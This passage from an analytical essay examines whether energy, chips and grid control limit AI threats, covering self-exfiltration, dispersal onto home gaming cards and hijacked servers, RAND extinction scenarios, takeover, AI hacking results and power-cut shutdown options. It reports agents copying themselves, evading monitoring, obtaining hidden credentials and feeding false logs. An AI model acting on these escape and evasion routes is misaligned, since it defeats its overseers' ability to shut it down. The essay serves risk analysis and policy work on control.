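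Scores from 2026 suggest a similar lag. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0, and o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3. That puts the small model 10 to 12 months behind them, although the uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the scores.

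More memory lets a laptop run better models, but the models have also improved without it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that could run on an expensive laptop with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best available model's score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 to 47, while the maximum memory stayed the same.

A small server can run models that are closer to the frontier. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB and fits on one server with eight data-centre chips. With cooling, the server would draw about 14 kW, as much as a dozen American homes. Some of the best *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, are this large. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says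 the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

A lag of a year matters more when progress is fast. The wave of mathematical results in 2026 took about six months, so a gaming card a year behind would run models about as capable as those from before the wave. But if a model in a data centre became dangerous and this trend continued, anyone with a good gaming card could run something about as capable a year or so later, as long as developers kept publishing their models.

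An AI system that escaped from a leading company wouldn't have to wait for a published model, because it could take its own parameters with it. In tests, some models have copied themselves to other machines. The new machine would still have to be big enough to run the model, and the leading companies don't say how large their best models are. A model that needed a full rack of chips could move to another data centre but not to a home computer.

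### Byrnes and the brain on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of brain-like AI, thinks even this may overestimate the hardware a dangerous system would need. His LessWrong post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concluded that a human-level AI could probably run on one gaming PC. He thinks the systems most likely to threaten humanity will use a more brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, rather than being larger language models.

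A person learns from far less text than a language model does, so an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person might need little hardware to train as well as to run. Most plans for controlling AI through its hardware assume that training needs a large site. If Byrnes is right, a small team could train a dangerous system on unmonitored equipment, and limits on large data centres wouldn't stop them.

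Whether a gaming PC would be enough depends largely on memory. A good gaming card already does enough arithmetic to match the lower estimates of the brain's computing speed, around 10¹⁴ operations per second. But the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and storing even one bit for each would take 12 to 125 terabytes, hundreds to thousands of times the 32 GB on an RTX 5090. Jacob Cannell's estimate that a brain-sized network needs about a thousand graphics processors also rests on this shortage of memory. Byrnes is right only if a machine can do what a brain does while storing a small fraction of the brain's connections. That seems possible, since models with 30 billion parameters already store more facts than any person knows. But nobody has built such a system, so there is no direct evidence for it.

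### Why a lone copy uses more energy

Today's models do pay a price for running in small places, because a copy that runs alone can't use batching to share the work of reading the model from memory. *The LLM Time Machine* reports speeds for one laptop that show how closely this reading sets the pace. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote 8 tokens per second, and one with 27 billion wrote 22. Both were compressed to about 0.6 bytes per parameter, so the laptop was reading about 350 GB per second in each case:

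72 billion × 0.6 bytes × 8 per second ≈ 350 GB per second

27 billion × 0.6 bytes × 22 per second ≈ 360 GB per second.

With batching, each reading of the model yields one token for every copy, though the chip also has to read each copy's own record of its conversation. If memory is the only limit, then:

energy per token = *P* × (*M* + *n* × *C*) ÷ (*B* × *n*).

Here *P* is the chip's power, *M* is the size of the model in memory, *C* is the size of one copy's record, *B* is how much the chip can read per second, and *n* is the number of copies. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 W and reads about 1,800 GB per second. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and a short conversation might need another 0.5 GB.

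| Copies sharing the card | Tokens per second for each copy | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 5.3 J |
| 24 | 64 | 0.37 J |

The lone copy uses 14 times as much energy per token. A real card would be slower in both cases, but the ratio would be similar.

A gaming card at home can run 24 copies at once if the conversations are short. An agent that has been working for hours may need many gigabytes of memory for its own record, which leaves room for only one or two copies on the card. Data centres avoid this limit by pooling the memory of many chips. The GB300 system, at about 41 W per copy and 30 tokens per second, used 1.4 J per token, including cooling, while running a much larger model. A single copy on the gaming card uses nearly four times as much energy per token, and its model is less capable.

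Some models narrow this gap by using only a small share of their parameters for each token, which helps copies that run alone. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion, so a single copy reads less than a tenth of the model for each token. But the gap widens as data centres get better equipment. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of capacity for running agents includes memory and the links between chips, where a home computer is weakest.

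Even so, the energy use wouldn't rule out dispersal. A computer with an RTX 5090 draws perhaps 700 W when busy, which is within the cautious figure of 1 kW per AI worker. Running one copy of the model at 109 tokens per second, it would produce more than nine million tokens a day. On the METR comparison, that is enough for at least one human workday, if the model were able to do the work.

### Splitting one model among many owners

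A model too large for one machine can run on several, each holding some of its layers. Each token must then pass through every machine in turn. Moving data from one machine to the next takes millionths of a second in a data centre, but hundredths of a second between homes.

Suppose a group wanted to run the trillion-parameter model on gaming cards in different homes. The parameters alone would fill 16 cards, and the group would need perhaps 20 to leave room for conversations. If each step between homes took 50 milliseconds, each token would take one second. An agent needs between 0.8 and 8 million tokens to do what a human does in a workday, so the same work would take it between nine days and three months. The cards could handle many copies at once, each at a different stage, so their total output could still be large. Software that guesses several tokens ahead would also speed up each copy.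 But each copy would still run far more slowly than the same model in a data centre, which would be a serious handicap in a conflict with people who could act within hours.

The machines' unreliability makes this worse, because their owners turn them off, play games on them and lose their internet connections. If each of the 20 machines were available 95% of the time, all 20 would be available together only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The group would need spare machines holding the same layers, and these extra machines would make the group easier to notice.

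Slow connections matter much less when each copy of a model fits on one machine. Copies can coordinate by sending text, and a copy that writes 100 tokens per second produces a few hundred bytes per second, which any home connection can carry. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem communicated in much the same way, through a shared database. So a dispersed group would do better with many small models than with a few large ones.

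### Chips outside the largest companies

Dispersed AI systems could use specialised AI chips as well as gaming cards. At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the largest single site had less than 2% of them. Ownership is more concentrated than location, though, and Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

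The remaining 29% is equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s. Much of it belongs to other cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms, which also build large sites. But Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of all chips to "Other" owners, which it can't identify in more detail from its data. A government would have trouble ordering a chip's owner to switch it off if nobody could identify the owner.

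One per cent of the world's stock of this hardware is equivalent to 157,000 H100s, or about 20,000 servers with eight chips each. At 2.5 W of site power per watt of chip power, they would draw about 275 MW, enough for 275,000 AI workers at 1 kW each. That is the load of a large data centre, but spread over a thousand office buildings, universities and small hosting companies, it would be an unremarkable 20 servers and 275 kW at each. The difficult part would be getting the servers, because renting them leaves bills and customer records, and the owners of hijacked ones would eventually notice the heavy use.

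### Computing in orbit

Some companies want to put data centres in space, where a satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027 as part of a project called Suncatcher.

The hardware launched by the start of 2026 was tiny in comparison. In May 2025 a Chinese project launched 12 satellites that could together perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as many as two or three H100s. That November the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100, which ran a small Google language model and trained an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare. These flights showed that ordinary AI chips can work in orbit for at least a short time. They provide little evidence about whether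 large numbers of chips could work there for years, with more radiation and nobody to repair them.

Size is another obstacle to putting data centres in space. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 W per square metre, and good panels turn perhaps 300 W of that into electricity, so a gigawatt would take over 3 square kilometres of panels. With no air or water to carry heat away, the data centre would have to radiate its heat. A flat radiator at 20 °C gives off about 750 W per square metre, counting both sides, so a gigawatt would need another 1.3 square kilometres of radiator, or more if sunlight falls on it.

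People could not shut down a data centre in orbit by cutting a power line on the ground or by walking in and unplugging it. But it would be hard to hide, because governments and hobbyists track satellites and few companies can launch them in large numbers. An AI in orbit could affect the Earth only through radio or laser links. I would count orbital computing as another kind of concentrated site, with an unusually secure power supply.

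### What a dispersed group could do

AI systems that move out of large data centres become harder to stop, but also slower, less capable or both. Large data centres have the newest chips and fast connections, and they can serve many copies of a model each time they read its weights from memory. However, people can also find these sites and disconnect them.

Ten thousand gaming cards in 10,000 homes would draw about 7 MW in total, spread far too thinly for a satellite to detect. With one copy of an AI model on each card, they could do the work of at least 10,000 people, as many as the leading AI companies employ, on tasks that a model about a year behind the frontier can handle. The copies could write software, run online businesses or scams, look for security holes, and recruit and pay human helpers. They could keep operating after the loss of any hundred sites. Copies stored on disks would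 use no electricity, so even a worldwide blackout wouldn't erase them.

The same group could not train a new leading model in any reasonable time, and it could run the largest existing ones only slowly. It would also find it hard to add hardware without being noticed. A card running all day adds about 17 kWh to a household's daily electricity use, more than half of what an average American home consumes in a day, and many owners would notice the bill, the heat or the noise. The group would still rely on internet providers, the public grid and the same chip factories as everyone else. To get much stronger, it would again need large data centres, which it would have to break into or earn enough money to rent. The people opposing it would have more than a thousand times as much computing capacity, unless they had switched off their own data centres to stop it.

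## How much energy and equipment a catastrophic attack would take

Ten thousand AI workers could do a great deal of planning in a year. At the cautious figure of 1 kW each, they would use about 88 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $8.8 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Carrying out an attack also takes energy, but the planners don't always have to supply it. A nuclear warhead with the force of 100,000 tonnes of TNT releases about 116 gigawatt-hours, more than those workers use in a year, and whoever orders the launch supplies none of it. But an attack that depends on making something in huge quantities needs its own factories, raw materials and power.

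The energy used to plan an attack is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to carry out. Whether the means already exist and who controls them matter much more.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tried to work out what an AI would need to kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to wipe out. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so the team looked for one in nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate warming with industrial gases. They did not consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

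Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an attack would have to kill nearly everyone to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attack would have to miss fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, Vermeer writes, the explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fallout couldn't cover all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive.

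They could not rule out engineered disease. Vermeer thinks it could in principle kill nearly everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The AI would then have to find and kill the survivors by other means while the people who ran its power plants were dead or dying. According to a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure that AI depends on would "almost certainly shut down" by then.

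Warming was the only scenario that the team accepted as a true extinction threat. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The obstacles are making that much gas and hiding the effort. The team also found it unclear what AI would contribute, since people who controlled the same factories would pose the same threat.

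From the three scenarios they drew up four things an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the means to keep running once the people who look after it are gone
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people's help and escape notice.

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail, though they also thought somebody could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

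The third requirement is easier to meet than full self-sufficiency, because the AI would only have to keep going until it had dealt with the survivors, which might take a few years.

The first requirement may not always hold. Vermeer argues that none of the three scenarios could cause extinction by accident, which seems right for those scenarios. But a machine-run industry that kept doubling could make the planet too hot for people through waste heat alone, even if no one intended to kill them.

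Judging each scenario separately may also understate the danger. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable, an attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to be nearly perfect. A small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Where manufacturing is the obstacle

A few hundred megatons is less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, so industry on this scale is clearly possible. A rough calculation gives an idea of the energy involved. Suppose the attack needed 300 megatons and each kilogram took 100 megajoules to make, an illustrative figure on the high side for bulk materials:

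3 × 10¹¹ kg × 10⁸ J per kg = 3 × 10¹⁹ J.

Spread over ten years, that energy averages about 95 GW, or about 0.5% of the rate at which humanity uses energy, so the world could easily supply it. But it is nearly twice what all the world's data centres drew in 2025, and the plants would have to produce about 80,000 tonnes a day. People own those plants, work in them, and deliver their raw materials. Scientists who monitor the atmosphere would probably notice a gradual release, while storing the gas for a sudden release would require an enormous stockpile.

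In this scenario, physical limits do protect against an attack, as sceptics hope. Ten thousand copies of the AI running on gaming cards could not make the gas themselves, however intelligent they were. They would need control of a large part of the chemical industry, or an industry of their own. This protection would weaken if machines could build factories without people, because an industrial base that doubled every year could soon produce much more than 80,000 tonnes a day.

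Nuclear war requires no manufacturing, because governments have already built the weapons and keep them ready. An AI would need a way to get them launched. The RAND team considered three: a government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control. The number of data centres makes almost no difference to any of these. Protection depends on how carefully governments control who, or what, can order a launch.

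Engineered disease falls between the two. It needs laboratories and supplies but not heavy industry, so a shortage of electricity or factories would hardly slow it down. The hard parts are skilled physical work and reaching people who have isolated themselves. An AI without a body would need human allies or capable robots for both. Robots that people buy for other purposes might eventually serve, and a separate RAND paper warns that millions of them could be "a software update away" from acting for a hostile AI. But the robots of late 2026 struggle to load a dishwasher, and laboratory work is much harder.

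### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory published a reply a month after the RAND study. Its main objection is that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that wanted control would likewise need to show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, which is much easier than finding every survivor.

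The example is more persuasive about deaths than about equipment. The bombing worked because Germany already had an army in the country and could bomb other cities next. Afterwards Germany kept control with soldiers, police and local officials. An AI would need some equivalent, whether robots, armed human allies or a captured government. So the ratio greatly understates what a takeover would require, even if that is still far less than extinction would require.

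The Observatory also argues that an AI in lasting control would have no reason to hurry. It could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time, and could order some people to help kill others. This would make most of RAND's requirements easier to meet. The AI would have much less need to hide, would already control the important physical systems, and could have people build and test the robots that would replace them. The warming scenario would also be easier, because the gases last for centuries and the AI could make three megatons a year in the open for a hundred years. The only requirement still unmet would be the objective of causing extinction, which an AI might never acquire.

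On this view, the decisive event is humans losing control, and whether extinction follows depends on the AI's goals. That seems right if the AI's control is lasting. An AI that relied on a fragile alliance, or on workers who might rebel, would have to act cautiously and might lose control before achieving its goals.

None of this makes the RAND study wrong, because it set out to examine only extinction. It gives good reason to doubt that an AI could quickly kill everyone with existing nuclear weapons, but little reassurance about takeover. The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence might use a method other than the three RAND examined. This is true, so the three scenarios can't prove a hypothesis about all scenarios. But nobody can estimate how much energy or equipment a method would take if it hasn't been described.

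Moon later worked on how people could lose control to AI without an attack. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) is an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who worked with Moon to model how groups of people and AI systems make decisions together. They started from social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, and tracked which combinations of members can settle a matter. People can lose influence when an organisation automates them out of decisions, when AI systems in effect become voting members, or when AI chooses which options people see. Boudreaux considers the last route the subtlest, because people don't notice that an option is missing if they never knew about it.

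Each delegation might be sensible by itself, but Boudreaux thinks the end state could be irreversible, because the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. The model shows how this could happen but gives no probability that it will. If it did happen, it would meet the definition of an existential threat, and the only equipment involved would be the data centres and office software people had bought for themselves.

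### Sotos and the systems an AI is connected to

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) separates the *central system* that does the thinking from the *peripheral systems* through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and communications. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that the danger lies in the peripheral systems. A superintelligence connected to nothing can't hurt anyone, while an asteroid, which has no intelligence, can destroy a civilisation. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people in two years through the Soviet security apparatus, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

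Part of this argument supports the idea that physical limits would protect people. Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately devises an unbeatable plan that requires billions of doses of something or transmitters all over the world. The machine can't produce these by thinking alone, so until somebody makes them, there is a "vulnerability window" in which people could still defeat the plan. He concludes that it is wise to limit the tools available to a superintelligence, even if it is far cleverer than the people limiting it. The warming scenario fits this description well, since the window would last as long as it took to make the gas.

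The rest of the argument makes physical limits a weaker check on the threat. Several peripheral systems that could end civilisation already exist, and people power and maintain them for their own reasons. A new superintelligence wouldn't need to build anything if it could control one of them. Sotos deliberately ignores how much power the central system uses, which is reasonable here because a nuclear arsenal is equally destructive whether the system that sets it off runs on 20 W or a gigawatt.

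Sotos goes further and argues that superintelligence would add little to the danger that people already pose. Suppose *N* people or machines could each end civilisation, by which Sotos means either extinction or a profound loss of technology, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. Then:

median years until the end = ln 0.5 ÷ (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)).

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack, the median time until the first attack is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same probability shortens that time by 28 days.

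The result depends on giving the superintelligence the same probability as a person. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which makes it as dangerous as about 50,000 such people. Adding it to the 3,000 people cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Sotos argues that the world is likely to have 50,000 people with this ability before it has a murderous superintelligence. He puts the number of researchers who have published repeatedly on genetic techniques at 180,000. If that many people already had the ability, the same superintelligence would shorten the median only from 3.8 years to about 3.0. But publishing on genetics is a very generous test of whether someone could end civilisation, and nobody knows the real value of either *N* or *P*.

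His practical advice doesn't depend on these numbers, because securing weapons and laboratories protects against people as well as machines. But it shifts the protection away from electricity and chips. Physical limits constrain an AI that has to build its own weapons, whereas the main obstacle to taking over existing ones is security, which people can get wrong.

### The energy cost of breaking into a network

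The best measurements on this subject come from computer security. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from its hardest simulated company network. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to gain administrative control of the research section without being told how. It succeeded in all 12 runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

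The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If the price covered the electricity, and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the most the run could have used is:

$168 ÷ $0.10 per kWh = 1,680 kWh.

At 10 cents per kWh, $168 would buy 1,680 kWh of electricity, about what an average American home uses in two months. This upper limit would double if electricity cost 5 cents, and it wouldn't hold if OpenAI charged less than its electricity cost. It also excludes the energy used to train the model. The run probably used much less, because the price has to cover chips and staff too. One programmer's use of coding agents took roughly 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, $168 corresponds to about 13 kWh, an average of 0.8 kW over the 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test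 in five hours*, so the limit for that run is 500 kWh.

Even at 1,680 kWh each, a million such attacks would use 1.7 TWh, about 1% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. A shortage of energy won't prevent digital attacks. The attacker doesn't need much equipment either, since the victims own the machines under attack and pay to run them.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The network was small, and the goal was narrow. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. But AISI thinks more money, better supporting software or a human partner could improve the models' results.

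Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautions that the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He expects open-weight models to match them during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025. An attacker could download such models and run them on its own hardware with the safeguards removed.

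### From intrusion to an existential threat

Breaking into a company would not by itself threaten humanity. According to Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the intrusion would also have to disrupt something people depend on, the disruption would have to spread to other services faster than anyone could contain it, and attempts to repair the damage would have to fail. Even then, the outcome would be existential only if people died out or permanently lost control of their future or the ability to rebuild civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. The AISI test provides some evidence for the intrusion but none for the later steps.

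Disruption can spread because communications need electricity, deliveries need communications, and power stations need deliveries. If phones and data links fail, repair crews are harder to organise, which can prolong the failure. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that spare equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can stop a cascade, and that people live in many places under very different conditions. Ransomware attacks paralysed the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and the American fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and both were operating again within weeks. A simultaneous attack on thousands of companies would be much worse, because they would compete for the same experts and spare parts.

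Sotos doubts that losing internet-connected systems would be an existential threat, since civilisation managed in 1995 without depending on a global internet. But this comparison somewhat understates the danger, because companies in 1995 had paper records, older equipment, and staff who knew how to work with both, and much of that is now gone. Going back would be slow, and many people could die in the meantime, especially if food and medicine stopped arriving. Still, a society that had to relearn the methods of 1995 would not have died out or permanently lost control of its future.

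Intrusion is probably more dangerous as a way of getting other things, such as the servers that a dispersed group of AI systems would need. Breaking into a thousand networks at $168 each would cost $168,000, though keeping control of them unnoticed would be harder. The AI systems could also pay human helpers with stolen money and blackmail officials with stolen secrets. Karnofsky's scenario depends on human allies and existing machines, and cheap intrusion would make both easier to acquire.

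The most destructive cyberattack would be one that shut down electricity across whole continents. It could kill a great many people, but it would also stop most data centres once their backup generators ran out of fuel. An AI that still depended on the grid would have good reason to leave it alone and break into computer systems without being noticed.

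## Whether people could cut the power in time

An AI system that needed the grid would have a reason to protect it, but the people who run the grid could still disconnect the system. They could do this without understanding how it worked or persuading it to stop, but they would have to know which buildings it was running in and cut off every source of electricity there before the system moved. Somebody would also need the authority to order the shutdown, and it is unclear who has that authority in the United States.

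### Why electricity is a useful point of control

A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is much harder to move or replace than a model's parameters, which anyone who has them can copy, or chips, which can be smuggled across a border. Because the site needs land, permits, a grid connection, and transformers that take years to arrive, governments can set conditions before it opens. Ireland's energy regulator already requires new data centres to provide new generating capacity. American voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Before a site opens, a government could also require operators to disclose what they will run and demonstrate that they can shut it down.

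Some utilities can also reduce the supply to large computing customers at short notice. Hydro-Québec can tell cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, with two hours' warning, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to 1 GW when the grid is under strain. These arrangements depend on the customers' cooperation, and two hours would give an AI system plenty of time to copy itself elsewhere. But they show that cutting the supply to a large computing site can be routine.

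### When a power cut would help most

In their October 2026 white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an escaped AI system in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Its developer or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
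| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection could be enough |
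| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The early steps could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or because nobody can agree soon enough that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures are not independent, since a capable system could cause several of them by deceiving or coercing the people responsible. They also see signs that agents in tests can already evade monitoring, and agents have obtained credentials their operators didn't know about.

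A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. As an example of a moderately dangerous system, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It demands payments described as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

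In this example, officials have only one building to disconnect, though it also houses other customers' machines. The example also assumes that the agent stayed there despite having access to hundreds of networks. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work on a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. They add that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Moving is easier for the small program that directs an agent than for the model, which may need a large server. If the program moved but still used a model in a known data centre, shutting down that data centre would stop the agent.

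They conclude that in the United States, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system. They identify five weaknesses, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions would apply. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. They consider a grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop".

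### What happens when a site loses the grid

Data centres are built to keep running when their grid power is cut. Batteries take over within milliseconds and typically last several minutes. Diesel generators start in that time and supply power for as long as they have fuel. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or two and arrange deliveries for longer outages.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. *Data Center Expert Warns Gigawatt-Scale AI Buildouts Could Trigger Rolling Blackouts* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes the industry veteran John Perella on a near-miss in Virginia, where a group of data centres went offline or switched to backup power together. In one such event there, in July 2024, a transmission line fault led about 60 data centres, with about 1,500 MW of demand, to switch automatically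 to their own power.

Sudden disconnections can also disturb everyone else's supply, because power plants briefly produce more than customers use. In July 2026, lights flickered from Washington DC to Chicago after a single data centre disconnected from the regional grid, 404 Media reported. Officials who wanted to disconnect many large sites at once would need grid operators to reduce generation at the same time, or they might black out the surrounding cities.

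Fuel is a weak point for the largest sites. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kWh of electricity per litre, so a site that drew 1 GW would need:

1,000,000 kW × 24 h ÷ 4 kWh per litre = 6 million litres a day.

A one-gigawatt data centre running on generators would need about 200 tanker trucks of fuel a day, which police could easily find and stop. A 275 kW group of servers in an office building would need only 1,650 litres a day, so a single 30,000-litre tanker could keep it running for 18 days.

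A day or two of stored fuel gives the system a long time to act if it can still use the internet, but matters much less if someone has already cut the site's network connections. Steps 5 and 6 of the ladder therefore work better together than separately. Step 4 is better than either when possible, because staff inside the building can also turn off the batteries and generators.

Some sites will hardly need the grid. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a campus in Utah that is getting 4 GW of gas generators, more than the city of Austin uses. A complex planned in Texas would have four nuclear reactors and three gas plants. At a gas-powered site, officials could close the pipeline instead of disconnecting a power line. A reactor already holds enough fuel for a year or more, so officials would have to shut down the reactor itself.

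The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, proposes banning power supplies that bypass the grid. Under such a ban, the utility could still disconnect a site, although the site would presumably have backup generators.

### Who could order a shutdown

According to The Future Society, a policy organisation, the United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system becomes dangerous, and no agency can verify where the most powerful chips are. Authority over grid connections is also in dispute. The energy secretary asked the federal energy regulator to write a rule that would connect large customers such as AI data centres sooner. E&E News' *Litigators build toolkit to fight AI data centers* quotes Mark Christie, a former head of the regulator, who calls this a massive expansion of federal power into state matters and says no statute authorises it. His objection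 concerns connecting sites, but a federal order to disconnect one could raise the same question of authority.

The main proposal in the US Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal security test. The bill covers companies that offer others a system whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off its users and shut it down.

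The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after any of these incidents outside a test:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

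The department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its system would take in about $137 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to comply, though the government could also sue.

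The bill doesn't mention electricity. DW describes the switch as a set of technical measures that the company would take to disable or slow its system. It would strengthen steps 2 and 3 of the Brown ladder. The bill would probably not cover the firm in the white paper's example, because a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one system. The developer might be large enough, but it would have no way to carry out the order. The department could widen the definitions by rule, which would help cover the firm but would not give the developer a way to carry out the order.

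The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump has opposed measures that might hinder the industry, and the accord that leading AI companies signed with him in September is voluntary.

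*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that a mandatory switch would itself be dangerous, which is a stronger objection than inconvenience. A mechanism that can stop systems used across the economy would attract hackers and hostile governments. That is a reason to make the switch hard to reach from the internet, and a breaker operated by hand would be safer in this respect than a remote command.

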